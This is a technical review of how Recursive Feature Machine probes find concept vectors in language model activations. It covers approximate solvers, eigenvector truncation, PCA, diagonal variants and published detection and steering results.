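Researchers usually judge approximate kernel solvers by their predictions, but concept vectors depend on the predictor's gradients. No published experiment appears to compare the AGOP eigenvectors from an exact kernel solve with those from an approximate one, on activations or other data. The probes in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) use exact kernel regression, so their concept vectors aren't affected by solver approximation.

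A predictor can have a large error in its gradient even when its predictions are nearly correct. Suppose the exact fit is f(x) = u·x, where u is a unit vector, and an approximate fit adds a small ripple, ε sin(ω v·x), along a perpendicular unit vector v. The ripple changes the prediction by at most ε, but its slope along v can reach εω. With ε = 0.01 and ω = 200, predictions change by at most 0.01, but the slope reaches 2.

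If the data points are spread evenly over the ripple's cycle, the mean squared slope is ε²ω²/2 = 2 along v and 1 along u. The exact AGOP is uuᵀ, but the approximate one is uuᵀ + 2vvᵀ, so the top eigenvector turns by 90 degrees, from u to v.

Conversely, Zhu and colleagues prove that an inaccurate predictor can yield a correct subspace. A low test error is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good concept vectors.

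A limit on how rough the error can be rules out the worst cases. *Asymptotic Theory for Linear Functionals of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) uses an inequality of the form

largest slope error ≤ A · (value error)^(1−a) · (roughness)^a, with a = (d + 2)/(2m).

Here A is a constant, the value error is a root-mean-square average, and the roughness measures the error function and its derivatives up to order m. In one dimension with m = 3, a is 1/2. If the roughness stays the same, reducing the value error by a factor of 100 then reduces the bound on the slope error by a factor of 10.

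The inequality requires m to be greater than d/2 + 1. The Laplace kernel's sharp peak gives it m = (d + 1)/2, which is too small by one half at every width. Averages of the squared slope are easier to control than its maximum. *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms* (Fischer and Steinwart, 2017) proves that for suitable kernels, ordinary kernel ridge regression also estimates some of the target's derivatives. The paper's rates describe how the error shrinks as samples are added, but they don't bound the error that a particular approximate solver introduces.

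Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction, provides indirect experimental evidence. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel by a weighted sum of many random waves. These classifiers can match the accuracy of full kernel machines, but in most of the experiments, adding more waves kept making them more robust. A predictor with steep slopes is easier to fool with a small change, so this suggests that a predictor's values may settle before its gradients do.

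The exception was the Laplace kernel with squared error, the combination RFMs normally use, where more waves did not consistently improve robustness. Yadav and colleagues also found large variability for the Laplace kernel, which they attribute partly to the heavy-tailed distribution of its random weights. A large weight gives a wave a high frequency, like the ripple above. But robustness depends on more than the average slope, and these experiments don't show how far any eigenvector turned.

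### How centres restrict the gradients

In the first round of an RFM with Nyström centres, M is the identity, and the predictor depends only on the distances from x to the m centres. We can write x as the sum of its projection onto the smallest flat subspace containing all the centres and a perpendicular remainder r. By Pythagoras' theorem, r affects those distances only through its length, so the predictor can't represent which directions perpendicular to the subspace matter.

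If the program averages gradients only at the centres, G has rank at most m − 1. Averaging over all n training points adds to each gradient a component parallel to that point's r. These components can raise the rank, but the spread of the activations outside the subspace determines their directions, and the labels affect only their size.

With √n centres for a million points, the subspace has at most 999 of 4,096 dimensions. If the concept's true direction were random relative to the subspace, about 24% of its squared length would lie within it, and the best concept vector there would be 60 degrees from the true direction. Real centres probably give a smaller error, since activations vary more in some directions than in others. With more than 4,096 centres, the subspace is normally the whole space and this limit disappears, though the number of centres still limits how finely the predictor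 can vary from place to place.

The restriction is stricter for inner-product kernels. As with exact fits, averaging over more points adds no dimensions, so G has rank at most m. Random features have a similar limit because their gradients are combinations of the random weight vectors. With fewer than d random features, G lies in a subspace chosen independently of the data.

### How early stopping smooths the gradients

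After t steps from zero, gradient descent with step size η has fitted a fraction 1 − (1 − ησ)ᵗ of the labels' component along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue σ. Ridge regression fits a fraction σ/(σ + λ), so stopping early has much the same effect as a larger λ. Both methods fit the components with small eigenvalues least. These are typically the parts of the function that vary fastest, and they affect its slopes more than its values.

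To see the effect on the AGOP, let the exact fit now be u·x + 0.01 sin(200 v·x). Suppose the eigenvalue σ satisfies ησ = 1 for the linear part and ησ = 0.001 for the ripple. After 100 steps, the solver has fitted all of the linear part but only 9.5% of the ripple. The mean squared slope along v is then 0.018 instead of 2, so the top eigenvector is u, whereas the exact solve gives v. The predictions of the two fits differ by less than 0.01.

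Whether this is an error depends on where the ripple came from. If it was noise in the labels, the early-stopped solver returned the better direction. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest iterative solvers for the leaves of xRFM as future work because early stopping might remove the need to tune λ. EigenPro's preconditioner also changes the relative speed at which the solver fits the top components. *Diving into the shallows* describes the method as equivalent to using a different, data-dependent kernel. This difference affects an early-stopped fit but disappears if the solver runs until it converges.

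A small residual does not show that the solver has converged, because the coefficients α, on which the gradients depend, can still have a large error. If the residual has size e along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue σ, the error in α along that eigenvector is e/(σ + λ), where λ is the ridge penalty. With e = 0.001 and σ = 0.001, the error is 1 without a ridge penalty and about 0.01 with λ = 0.1.

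A safer test is to monitor G itself. The program can compute the gradients at a few thousand fixed points after t steps and again after 2t, then measure the largest principal angle between the leading subspaces of the two estimates of G. Doubling the steps matters because a slowly converging solver changes very little from one step to the next. Once this angle is well below the angle produced by resampling the prompts, further steps are unlikely to improve the concept vectors noticeably.

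### Many local subspaces

xRFM's solves within each leaf are exact, so the ripple problem doesn't arise from the solver. The difficulty is that a tree returns a separate AGOP for every leaf, while steering usually calls for one direction per layer.

Local subspaces can be informative. Beaglehole and colleagues built a function that depends on coordinates 1, 3 and 5 when x₀ is positive and on coordinates 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. xRFM split the data on x₀, and each leaf's AGOP then identified the correct three coordinates. In an ordinary RFM, those six coordinates and x₀ would all appear relevant, without the two cases being separated. If a concept such as deception depended on different directions in code and in conversation, a tree could in principle reveal it.

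Averaging the leaves' AGOPs, weighted by the number of points in each leaf, gives a single matrix G. This is the AGOP of the whole tree's predictor, but it leaves out the jumps between leaves. Suppose the first split separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly, and each leaf predicted a constant, 1 or 0. The gradient would be zero at every training point, so G would be zero, although the predictor depends entirely on the split direction v. Real splits are less clean, but a split along the concept direction still removes part of the concept from the leaves' gradients. It is therefore worth keeping the split vectors as well when using a tree to find concept vectors.

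Another solution is to use the variant of xRFM that averages predictions over nearby leaves. Its weights change smoothly as x crosses a split, so the gradient of the averaged predictor includes the change from one leaf to the other. In either case, the program has to use the original gradients rather than average the leaves' feature matrices. xRFM divides each of these matrices by its own largest entry, so averaging them would give too much weight to leaves where the predictor hardly changes.

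Splitting also leaves fewer points for estimating each subspace. If the relevant directions are the same everywhere, a leaf with one thirty-second of the data has roughly 5.7 times the sampling error of a fit to all the points. One can check for real local differences by comparing the principal angles between leaves with the angles that resampling produces within a leaf. If the two sets of angles are similar, the leaves probably share one subspace and their estimates differ only through sampling noise.

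## What is lost by truncating the eigenbasis or keeping only the diagonal?

An RFM program can shrink its feature matrix M by keeping only the top k eigenvectors, or only the diagonal. Each round builds on the previous round's matrix, so how much is lost depends on when the program shrinks M.

### Cuts after the loop and cuts inside it

After the last round, k only determines how many concept vectors to report. The third eigenvector is the same whether a researcher reports three or ten, so they can compute ten and decide later how many to report. Steering papers often report one. Davarmanesh and colleagues take the top eigenvector of the final feature matrix, while *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) takes the top eigenvector of the AGOP from the round with the best predictor.

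Truncating inside the loop replaces M with a rank-k matrix before the next fit. This can happen by accident, for example when a program computes a fractional power with an iterative eigensolver that returns only k eigenvectors. Later iterations can never recover the discarded directions.

Suppose M maps a direction u to zero. For a distance kernel or an inner-product kernel, the gradient of the fitted predictor at any point x is M times some vector s. M is symmetric, so

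uᵀ∇f(x) = uᵀMs = (Mu)ᵀs = 0.

If M maps a direction u to zero, the slope along u is zero everywhere, so uᵀGu = 0. Because G has no negative eigenvalues, Gu = 0 too, and any positive power of G also maps u to zero. The next M therefore maps to zero every direction that the present M does, so its range (the set of vectors it can produce) lies inside the present range, and the rank cannot increase.

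This matters when some directions become visible only in later rounds. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, study the function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

with random inputs of ±1. They use a variant of the RFM that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP. With 500 coordinates and about 270 samples, the first fit detects only x₁ and x₂. Later fits give these two coordinates more weight, which makes the products easier to learn, and x₃ and x₄ emerge within ten rounds. A program that kept only x₁ and x₂ after the first round would never find the other two. The best predictor it could then reach is x₁ + x₂, which explains half the variance of f.

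Cheng and colleagues prove that for a linear target, with unlimited data and inputs of equal variance in every direction, the first round of a linear RFM identifies the relevant subspace exactly, and later rounds only change the weights within it. Truncation that keeps the whole subspace is then harmless. To see whether concepts resemble this case, a researcher can run the untruncated loop on a few of them and measure the principal angles between the leading subspaces after the first and last rounds.

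### Adding a multiple of the identity

The standard safeguard is to add a term ηI to G, as Zhu and colleagues do in their May 2026 central-subspace paper. This term gives M full rank, so M no longer maps any direction to zero. The 2025 paper calls the safeguard essential in its experiments on functions like the one above, along with rescaling M and drawing fresh samples in every round.

The analysis by Cheng and colleagues shows how a direction recovers. Let m be the weight of one relevant direction in M, μ its eigenvalue in the AGOP of the true linear function, and λ the ridge penalty. When M is the square root of G + εI, one round changes the weight to

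√(ε + μ(m/(m + λ))²).

If a cut sets m to zero and ε is zero, m stays at zero. For M = G + ηI, the same algebra gives a new weight of η + μ(m/(m + λ))². The table shows the weight of a direction with μ = 1 and λ = 0.1 after a cut has set that weight to zero.

| Rounds after the cut | Square root, ε = 0 | Square root, ε = 0.0001 | M = G + ηI, η = 0.01 | M = G + ηI, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
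| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.001 |

With the square root, even a small weight grows quickly. With M = G + ηI, the new weight depends on the square of the old one when m is small, so the direction's weight stays small if η is too small. In this example, η has to be above about 0.003 to avoid this.

In their 2026 experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a much larger safeguard, η = d/100, which is 1 at their width of 100. The linear part of their one-direction target also contributes an eigenvalue of 1, so the first update weights the relevant direction only about 1.4 times as much as the others in the distance.

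A safeguard such as a positive ε isn't always necessary. The proofs in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* require one, but the paper's matrix-completion results were unchanged with ε = 0. Those runs started from the identity and truncated nothing, so every direction had some weight at the start.

Truncation also saves less computation with the safeguard. For the 12,051 HaluEval examples at width 4,096, a dense round with M = G takes 3.8 trillion operations. If M has rank 20, the whole round can run in 20 coordinates and takes 0.6 trillion, nearly all of it for the kernel solve. With a safeguard, the program has to compute gradients in all 4,096 coordinates to detect any direction that should return, which raises the total to about 1.8 trillion, even with an iterative eigensolver. With only a few hundred prompts, the exact reduction to n − 1 coordinates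 makes truncation unnecessary.

### How the matrix power changes a cut

Taking a power of G keeps the eigenvectors in the same order but changes the share of the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) that truncation removes. If G has eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, its square root has eigenvalues 1, 0.32 and 0.1. Keeping only the top eigenvector retains 90% of the trace with the plain AGOP, but only 71% with the square root. A rule that keeps at least 95% of the trace selects two eigenvectors with the plain AGOP and all three with the square root.

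If two activations differ by 1 along the first eigenvector and by 3 along the third, their squared distance is 1 + 0.09 with the plain AGOP and 1 + 0.9 with its square root. Dropping the third eigenvector removes 8% of the squared distance in the first case and 47% in the second. Tomàs and colleagues describe 1/2 as the common choice of power, so a value of k that worked with M = G may be too small for their version of the algorithm.

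### Choosing k

One common rule keeps the top eigenvectors until their eigenvalues add up to a fixed share of the trace, but it fails when many tiny eigenvalues have a large total. At width 4,096, adding a safeguard ηI with η = 0.01 adds 41 to the trace. If G has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1, a 95% rule then keeps nearly 3,900 directions. Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their setting, the safeguard makes up almost the whole trace as d grows. Subtracting η from every eigenvalue first removes the safeguard's contribution, but noise in the fitted predictor can inflate the trace in the same way. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that in one case the relevant subspace's share of the AGOP's trace tends to zero, even when the average covers the whole population of inputs.

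Another rule truncates at the largest eigengap. This makes the subspace stable, but it can leave out relevant directions. For the four-variable function above, the exact AGOP has eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the rest are zero. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the rule keeps only one of the four relevant directions. A smooth spectrum such as 1/j also has its largest gap after the first eigenvalue, regardless of the concept.

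Validation accuracy measures usefulness more directly, and a program can test every k up to ten with a single set of eigenvectors. But a search that stops at the first k that doesn't improve accuracy can stop too early. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent, symmetric around zero and have different variances. The eigenvectors of the AGOP of x₁x₂x₃ are the three coordinate axes. Accuracy is 50% with one or two of these directions and 100% with all three.

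Small validation sets add noise. At 90% accuracy on 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is often larger than the difference in accuracy between neighbouring values of k.

Accuracy is even less informative for a cut inside the loop. In the modular arithmetic experiments of Mallinar and colleagues, the feature matrix improved well before test accuracy did, so accuracy could not have guided an early cut. They tracked the improvement partly by how close the matrix was to circulant, meaning that each row is the one above it shifted by one place. Such a matrix can have many eigenvalues of similar size, in which case keeping only a small number k of eigenvectors would discard much of the matrix.

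Validation accuracy is the natural rule for choosing k in detection. Steering along individual eigenvectors requires each one's eigenvalue to be clearly separated from those on either side. Inside the loop, a generous k with a safeguard is safer than any of the three rules, because a direction that looks useless in the first round may matter later.

### Reducing the activations with PCA first

Projecting the activations onto their top q principal components before fitting amounts to truncating M before the first round. By the same range argument, every concept vector then lies in the span of those q components, but the components are chosen without using the labels.

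The projection takes little computation, because probes for different concepts can share it if they are trained on the same activations. For the 12,051 HaluEval examples, a round in 100 coordinates takes about 0.64 trillion operations instead of 3.8 trillion.

PCA can discard directions that a probe needs. It keeps directions with large variance, while a probe needs the class means to be far apart relative to the spread within each class. Suppose two equally common classes each have variance 0.05 along some direction, and their means are four standard deviations apart. If the values are Gaussian, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 97.7% of prompts correctly. The total variance along that direction is 0.25, so PCA will probably discard it if the average direction has variance 1.

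*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that, in a model fine-tuned on two datasets in turn, a linear probe can tell activations associated with the earlier dataset from those associated with the later one. The first ten principal components together explain less than 30% of the variance, and the two groups overlap completely on the first two. Keeping only those two would remove most or all of the signal, though the overlap doesn't show how many components a probe would need.

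In a model compression experiment, Shihab and colleagues kept the half of the dimensions with the most variance. Mistral-7B's MMLU accuracy fell sharply, but its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.24 to 6.12. A reduction can therefore look acceptable on ordinary text while removing much of the information a particular task needs.

Sakr and Khailany (2024) had more success with projected activations in *ESPACE*, compressing GPT3-22B by about 50% with a perplexity increase of 0.18. For a square weight matrix, this compression keeps a quarter of the activation dimensions. But they retrained the models to adapt to the projections, and some of their candidate projections used loss gradients. A probe can also adapt to projected activations if it is trained on them, but it can't recover a concept that the projection has removed.

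The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that PCA did worse than most baselines at steering and concept detection in recent benchmarks. Those tests used principal components as the concept vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about PCA as a first step.

### A few very large coordinates

A further problem for PCA on language model activations is that, in many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than all the others. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these massive activations as pervasive and traces them to a single input channel of one feed-forward network. In Qwen3-4B, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they arise at one layer on the first token, and the residual connections carry them to later layers. They also seem hard to prevent by changing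 the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared in that channel.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect PCA in the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For the Qwen model, a rule that keeps 95% of the variance would retain only that component and discard nearly everything a probe could use. Even a very high share of explained variance can be misleading. Their sparse autoencoders for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

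Leaving out the first token position reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. A probe on the last token of each prompt already leaves out the first position, so it probably avoids most of the problem in Llama. For other models, the variances are worth checking before choosing q.

Delisle and Tan remove the first component before training their autoencoders and add it back afterwards. A probe could similarly use the first component as a separate, rescaled input and apply PCA to the rest. Another option, from Sakr and Khailany, is to scale every activation to length one when computing the components, so that a few very long vectors can't dominate.

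Skipping PCA doesn't entirely solve the problem. If one direction has 99.7% of the variance, it also contributes 99.7% of the average squared distance between activations, so it dominates the kernel in the first round. An RFM can reduce that direction's weight in later rounds if the labels don't depend on it, but it can't recover directions that PCA has removed.

### Keeping only the diagonal

The diagonal of G contains the mean squared slope along each coordinate. It has d entries instead of d², so at width 4,096 it takes 16 KB instead of 67 MB. For the concatenated layers of Llama 3.1 70B, it takes 2.6 MB instead of 1.7 TB. It can be raised to a power entry by entry, without an eigendecomposition.

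With 400 prompts at width 4,096, a diagonal round takes about 2.6 billion operations, compared with 29 billion for a dense round with M = G. But the full AGOP takes only 0.5 billion in 399 coordinates, after a one-off rotation of the data. The diagonal version can't use that rotation because its results depend on the original coordinates. For small prompt sets, the diagonal is therefore useful only if it gives better results.

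Keeping only the diagonal can work when the label depends on a few individual coordinates. Zhu and colleagues (2025) fitted a Laplace kernel to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ on inputs with 200 coordinates. The diagonal entries, which are the mean squared slopes along each coordinate, identified the three relevant coordinates with about 24 samples, far too few for accurate predictions. They also prove that, for suitable kernels and random ±1 inputs, somewhat more than √d samples per round (√d is 64 at width 4,096) are enough to learn a function whose terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate.

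This efficiency depends on knowing the right coordinates in advance. Rotating the four-variable function at random removed its dependence on individual coordinates, so learning it required the full matrix, more samples, and about 40 rounds instead of 10. The runs with plotted eigenvalues used about 1,700 samples at width 200, compared with 270 at width 500 for the unrotated function.

Columns in a table often have individual meanings, so *xRFM* tunes whether to use the full AGOP or only its diagonal. Even for tables, the diagonal loses information about how columns act together, which only the off-diagonal entries can show. In one leaf of the taxi-tip model, Beaglehole and colleagues found that increasing the fare code and increasing a tax variable had opposite effects on the prediction, while in two other leaves the effects were neutral or reinforced each other.

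Keeping only the diagonal can lose all information about which direction a function depends on. In the example from the start, f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², every entry of the AGOP is 8, so keeping only the diagonal gives 8 times the identity, which has no preferred direction. The function (x₁ − x₂)² can produce the same diagonal, although it depends on the perpendicular direction.

This matrix doesn't help the next round of the RFM, because it multiplies every squared distance by 8. With it, the points (3, −2) and (−2, 3), where f has the same value, are 20 apart, while (3, −2) is 11.7 from (−1, −1), where f has a different value. With the full AGOP, these distances are 0 and 8.5.

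A concept direction in the residual stream is probably more like this example than like a column in a table. In a model such as Llama, one can merge the scale factors of the normalisation layers into the surrounding weights, then rotate the residual stream by any orthogonal matrix and undo the rotation in those weights. The model's outputs stay the same and the full AGOP rotates with the activations, but its diagonal changes.

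For a random unit direction v at width 4,096, the diagonal of vvᵀ is about as spread out as if 1,400 coordinates had equal weight. The coordinate axis with the largest entry typically lies about 87 degrees from v, so reading a concept vector off the diagonal would fail almost completely.

Massive activations show that trained models have some special coordinates, but those coordinates may be unrelated to the concept. Keeping only the diagonal makes more sense for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder is trained to give each latent its own meaning. For a million latents, the diagonal takes 4 MB, while the full matrix takes 4 TB.

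For the residual stream, a possible compromise is to compute the full AGOP once, rotate the activations into its eigenvectors, and keep only the diagonal in later rounds. With a fractional power, this takes one eigendecomposition instead of one per round. This approach loses nothing in the linear setting of Cheng and colleagues, because the eigenvectors stay fixed after the first round. For a nonlinear concept, the eigenvectors may keep rotating in later rounds, which the diagonal would not capture.

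## What have published language model studies done, and does the extra computation pay?

Published RFM probes on language models have mostly used 50 to a few thousand labelled prompts, and have kept one to six eigenvectors. Exact computation is feasible at this size, so the more important question is whether an RFM finds better directions than a linear probe does.

### Settings in published studies

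Beaglehole and colleagues trained RFM probes for seven detection tasks. The settings and results here come from the first version of their paper, *Aggregate and conquer*; a later version appeared in *Science* in 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* uses RFM directions to steer four models towards 11 behaviours, such as writing C++ code or summarising a post. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, applied the method to MusicGen-large, which generates music from text descriptions.

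| Use | Models and widths | Training examples per probe | RFM rounds | Eigenvectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Llama 3.1 8B (4,096), Llama 3.3 70B (8,192), Gemma 2 9B (3,584) | 300 for HaluEval-Wild, 2,000 for TruthGen, 7,000 for FAVA | 8, or 3 with six classes | 1, 2, 3 or 6 |
| Contextual steering | Llama 3.2 1B (2,048), Qwen2.5 7B (3,584), Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 50 to 200 | Best of 1 to 10 | 1 |
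| Music steering | MusicGen-large (2,048) | Clips from SynTheory, a synthetic dataset | Best of 15 | 1 |

The results table in *Aggregate and conquer* lists slightly larger training sets, such as 7,360 for FAVA, because it also counts the validation examples used to fit the final classifier. For HaluEval, the table lists 12,051 examples, but the appendix describes 3,997 training samples, so the kernel matrices may have been much smaller than the total suggests. Both language model papers give the exact solution for the kernel coefficients, with every training point as a centre.

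For each layer, the contextual steering paper tries four bandwidths, three values of λ and up to ten rounds, and keeps the combination whose steering vector gives scores that correlate best with the labels on validation prompts. This requires the top eigenvector after every round, so Llama 3.1 8B needs 3,840 eigenvectors per behaviour. At half a second per dense eigendecomposition, as assumed earlier, they would take 32 minutes. Working instead in the coordinates that 200 prompts span, of which there are at most 199, would take 38 seconds at 10 milliseconds per eigenvector.

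The paper also reports the time needed to tune the steering strength for the same model on an A40 GPU. A grid search over fixed strengths took 65 minutes on average, because the model had to generate text for every value. The paper's method took about three minutes. Even the wasteful way of computing eigenvectors is tolerable compared with the grid search, but it would be the slowest step by far if used with the faster method. UC San Diego's figure of under a minute on one A100, with fewer than 500 samples, covers both finding a concept's patterns and steering towards it, so it doesn't show how long the RFM took.

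Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *DANCE*, use the whole feature matrix M instead of a few eigenvectors. They fit an RFM to image embeddings from vision-language models such as CLIP, multiply the embeddings by M^(1/2), and find each image's nearest neighbours. From the neighbours' labels they build a set of candidate labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. This guarantee requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, but not M to be accurate. An approximate M fitted on separate images would therefore preserve the guarantee, though it could make the sets larger and less useful.

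### The case for a linear probe

The strongest objection to the extra computation is that a linear probe already provides a direction. Its AGOP has rank one, so finding the direction doesn't require a loop or an eigenvector computation. The difference between the two class means takes even less computation, about 1.6 million additions for 400 prompts at width 4,096.

The extra computation for RFMs hardly matters with a few hundred prompts. After the exact reduction to n − 1 coordinates, fitting and tuning RFMs at 31 layers takes about 1% as many operations as the forward passes that produce the activations. The difference matters a great deal with a million labelled tokens, because ridge regression takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations at width 4,096, while a single exact kernel solve takes 10,000 times as many and RFMs repeat it in every round.

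In either case, someone has to write, tune and check more code for an RFM. That is worthwhile only if the directions are better.

### Detection results

Beaglehole and colleagues tried RFMs, linear regression and logistic regression both as the probes at each layer and as the final classifier. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 1.

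| Task | RFM directions, RFM classifier | RFM directions, linear classifier | Linear directions, linear classifier | Logistic directions, logistic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | .939 | .938 | .931 | .934 |
| HaluEval, general questions | .720 | .721 | .711 | .638 |
| FAVA | .652 | .652 | .620 | .355 |
| HaluEval-Wild | .628 | .619 | .619 | .650 |
| AgentHarm | .689 | .815 | .798 | .720 |
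| ToxicChat | .722 | .645 | .687 | .682 |
| TruthGen | .870 | .890 | .884 | .874 |

The two middle columns give the cleanest comparison. Both methods use a linear final classifier, and on the binary tasks both use one direction per layer, so they differ only in how they find the directions. The RFM directions score higher on five tasks, lower on one and the same on one. The average gain is 0.004.

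The full RFM method reached 93.8% accuracy on HaluEval, compared with 92.9% for the linear method and 93.5% for logistic regression. It made about one-eighth fewer errors than the linear method. Its gain over logistic regression was about as large as the variation between test splits.

RFM directions have their largest advantage on FAVA, but the standard deviations on that dataset are around 0.05. The 20 test splits all come from the same 460 examples, so much of the uncertainty remains after averaging over them. The difference in accuracy, 68.4% against 66.1%, is about 11 of those examples.

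Logistic regression's very low F1 score on FAVA probably has little to do with the direction. That score and its 61.4% accuracy imply that the classifier flagged roughly 14% of the examples, when about 46% contained a hallucination. A lower cutoff could raise F1 without changing the direction. Beaglehole and colleagues also left logistic regression at its default settings, but tried 30 combinations for each RFM and 11 penalties for linear regression.

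Some entries in the published table may be copying errors, because different classifiers rarely have exactly the same accuracy, F1 and standard deviations. On FAVA, the two methods with RFM directions match on all four figures, as do the two methods with a linear final classifier on HaluEval-Wild.

On ToxicChat, RFM directions from the best single layer scored lower than linear regression on all three models, with .566 against .648 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best ToxicChat result for Llama 3.1 8B, .729, combined linear directions with an RFM as the final classifier. That RFM has one input per layer, so its AGOP is a 32-by-32 matrix that takes almost no computation. RFMs did better on AgentHarm, which contains harmful requests for AI agents. The best single layer of Llama 3.3 70B scored .850 with an RFM, .731 with logistic regression and .669 with linear regression.

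Combining layers often helped more than replacing the linear probe. On HaluEval's general questions, it raised the linear method's accuracy from 78.6% to 84.0%. Switching from linear to RFM directions then added 0.6 points.

The case for a nonlinear probe is stronger for music. Zhao and colleagues trained probes to recognise seven kinds of musical attribute. Averaged across the seven, an RFM scored 0.942, a small neural network 0.929 and a linear probe 0.685. Part of the gap may come from how each method summarises a clip, since the best RFM used activations averaged over the whole clip and an RFM on the last token scored 0.776. But the neural network scored nearly as well as the best RFM, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from being nonlinear and that other nonlinear probes share it.

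### Steering results

Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, using directions learned from 300 examples. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. RFM directions did best overall, followed by the other two regression methods, with class-mean differences and PCA behind them. PCA never produced a valid translation. To check the ratings, the researchers ran 15 of the programs rated 5. Fourteen worked, and the other worked after they removed an extra brace. When they steered between human languages, all five methods did about equally well.

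They also present learning from graded labels, such as product ratings from 1 to 5, as an advantage of RFMs over logistic regression, PCA and mean differences. Linear regression can also learn from such labels, so this does not address the rank-one objection.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* has a broader comparison. The paper's method varies the multiple of a steering direction that it adds at each token. The multiple is the dot product of the current activation with a learned "sensing vector", plus a constant. The sensing vectors are trained on ten example completions, with the language model and the steering directions frozen. The table shows average accuracy over the 11 behaviours.

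| Model | Fixed strength: RFM | Logistic | Mean difference | Contextual strength: RFM | Logistic | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.6 |

The RFM direction is best on none of the four models with a fixed strength, but with a contextual strength it is best on three and ties with logistic regression on the fourth. Each average covers 550 completions, which gives a standard error of up to about two points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

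Averaged over the models, the contextual strength adds 13 points for RFM directions. With it, RFM directions are about 3 points better than either alternative. The comparison of token positions by Davarmanesh and colleagues showed that other choices can also matter more than the type of probe.

Beaglehole is an author of all four papers described here, so none is an independent test of the method. The contextual steering results are somewhat more credible because they include a setting in which the authors' own method loses.

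### When a second direction should matter

Beaglehole and colleagues say an RFM should be useful when a label depends nonlinearly on a few directions or when it depends on more than one direction. In the first case, an RFM can outperform a linear probe even when it returns a single vector. For example, if the label is 1 when u·x is very high or very low and 0 near the middle, a linear probe may detect no trend along u, but the AGOP still identifies u.

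Detecting contradictions plausibly requires two directions. Suppose x₁ = ±1 represents what a document claims and x₂ = ±1 represents what the model's answer claims. The answer contradicts the document when the signs differ, so the label is f = (1 − x₁x₂)/2. If all four combinations are equally common, both classes have mean (0, 0), and neither a mean difference nor linear regression can recover either direction. The gradient of f is −(x₂, x₁)/2, and its outer product averages to a quarter of the identity matrix, so the AGOP identifies both directions, with equal eigenvalues.

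But adding a fixed vector can't remove the contradictions. Raising x₁ by 2 corrects the case (−1, 1) but turns the consistent case (−1, −1) into a contradiction. A contextual strength can remove them with one steering direction. Let the direction be (1, 0) and the sensing vector (−1, 1), so the model adds x₂ − x₁ to x₁. Every case then ends with x₁ = x₂, and the consistent cases don't change. In this example we need the second direction to decide how far to steer, and keeping only the top eigenvector would lose it.

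A linear probe with six outputs has an AGOP of rank up to six, so a task with several classes can produce several directions without a nonlinear probe. On the six-class HaluEval-Wild task, the RFM had no clear advantage.

The detection results give little sign that extra eigenvectors helped. When Beaglehole and colleagues used an RFM as the final classifier, they kept two eigenvectors per layer for HaluEval, AgentHarm and TruthGen. With a linear final classifier they kept only the top one, and this version scored nearly the same on HaluEval and better on the other two. Because the classifier also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second eigenvector. On ToxicChat, where both versions kept one eigenvector, changing the classifier alone moved F1 from .645 to .722.

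Steering music generation along a single direction can fail to produce the target. Zhao and colleagues steered with the top eigenvector of a separate RFM for each target, then classified the generated clips with their probes. The table compares how well the probes recognise each attribute with how often steering at the highest strength produced the target.

| Attribute | Linear probe accuracy | RFM probe accuracy | Target reached by steering | Chance |
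|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | .761 | .850 | .824 | .083 |
| Chords | .834 | .984 | .344 | .250 |
| Time signatures | .729 | .900 | .245 | .125 |
| Chord progressions | .725 | .943 | .114 | .053 |
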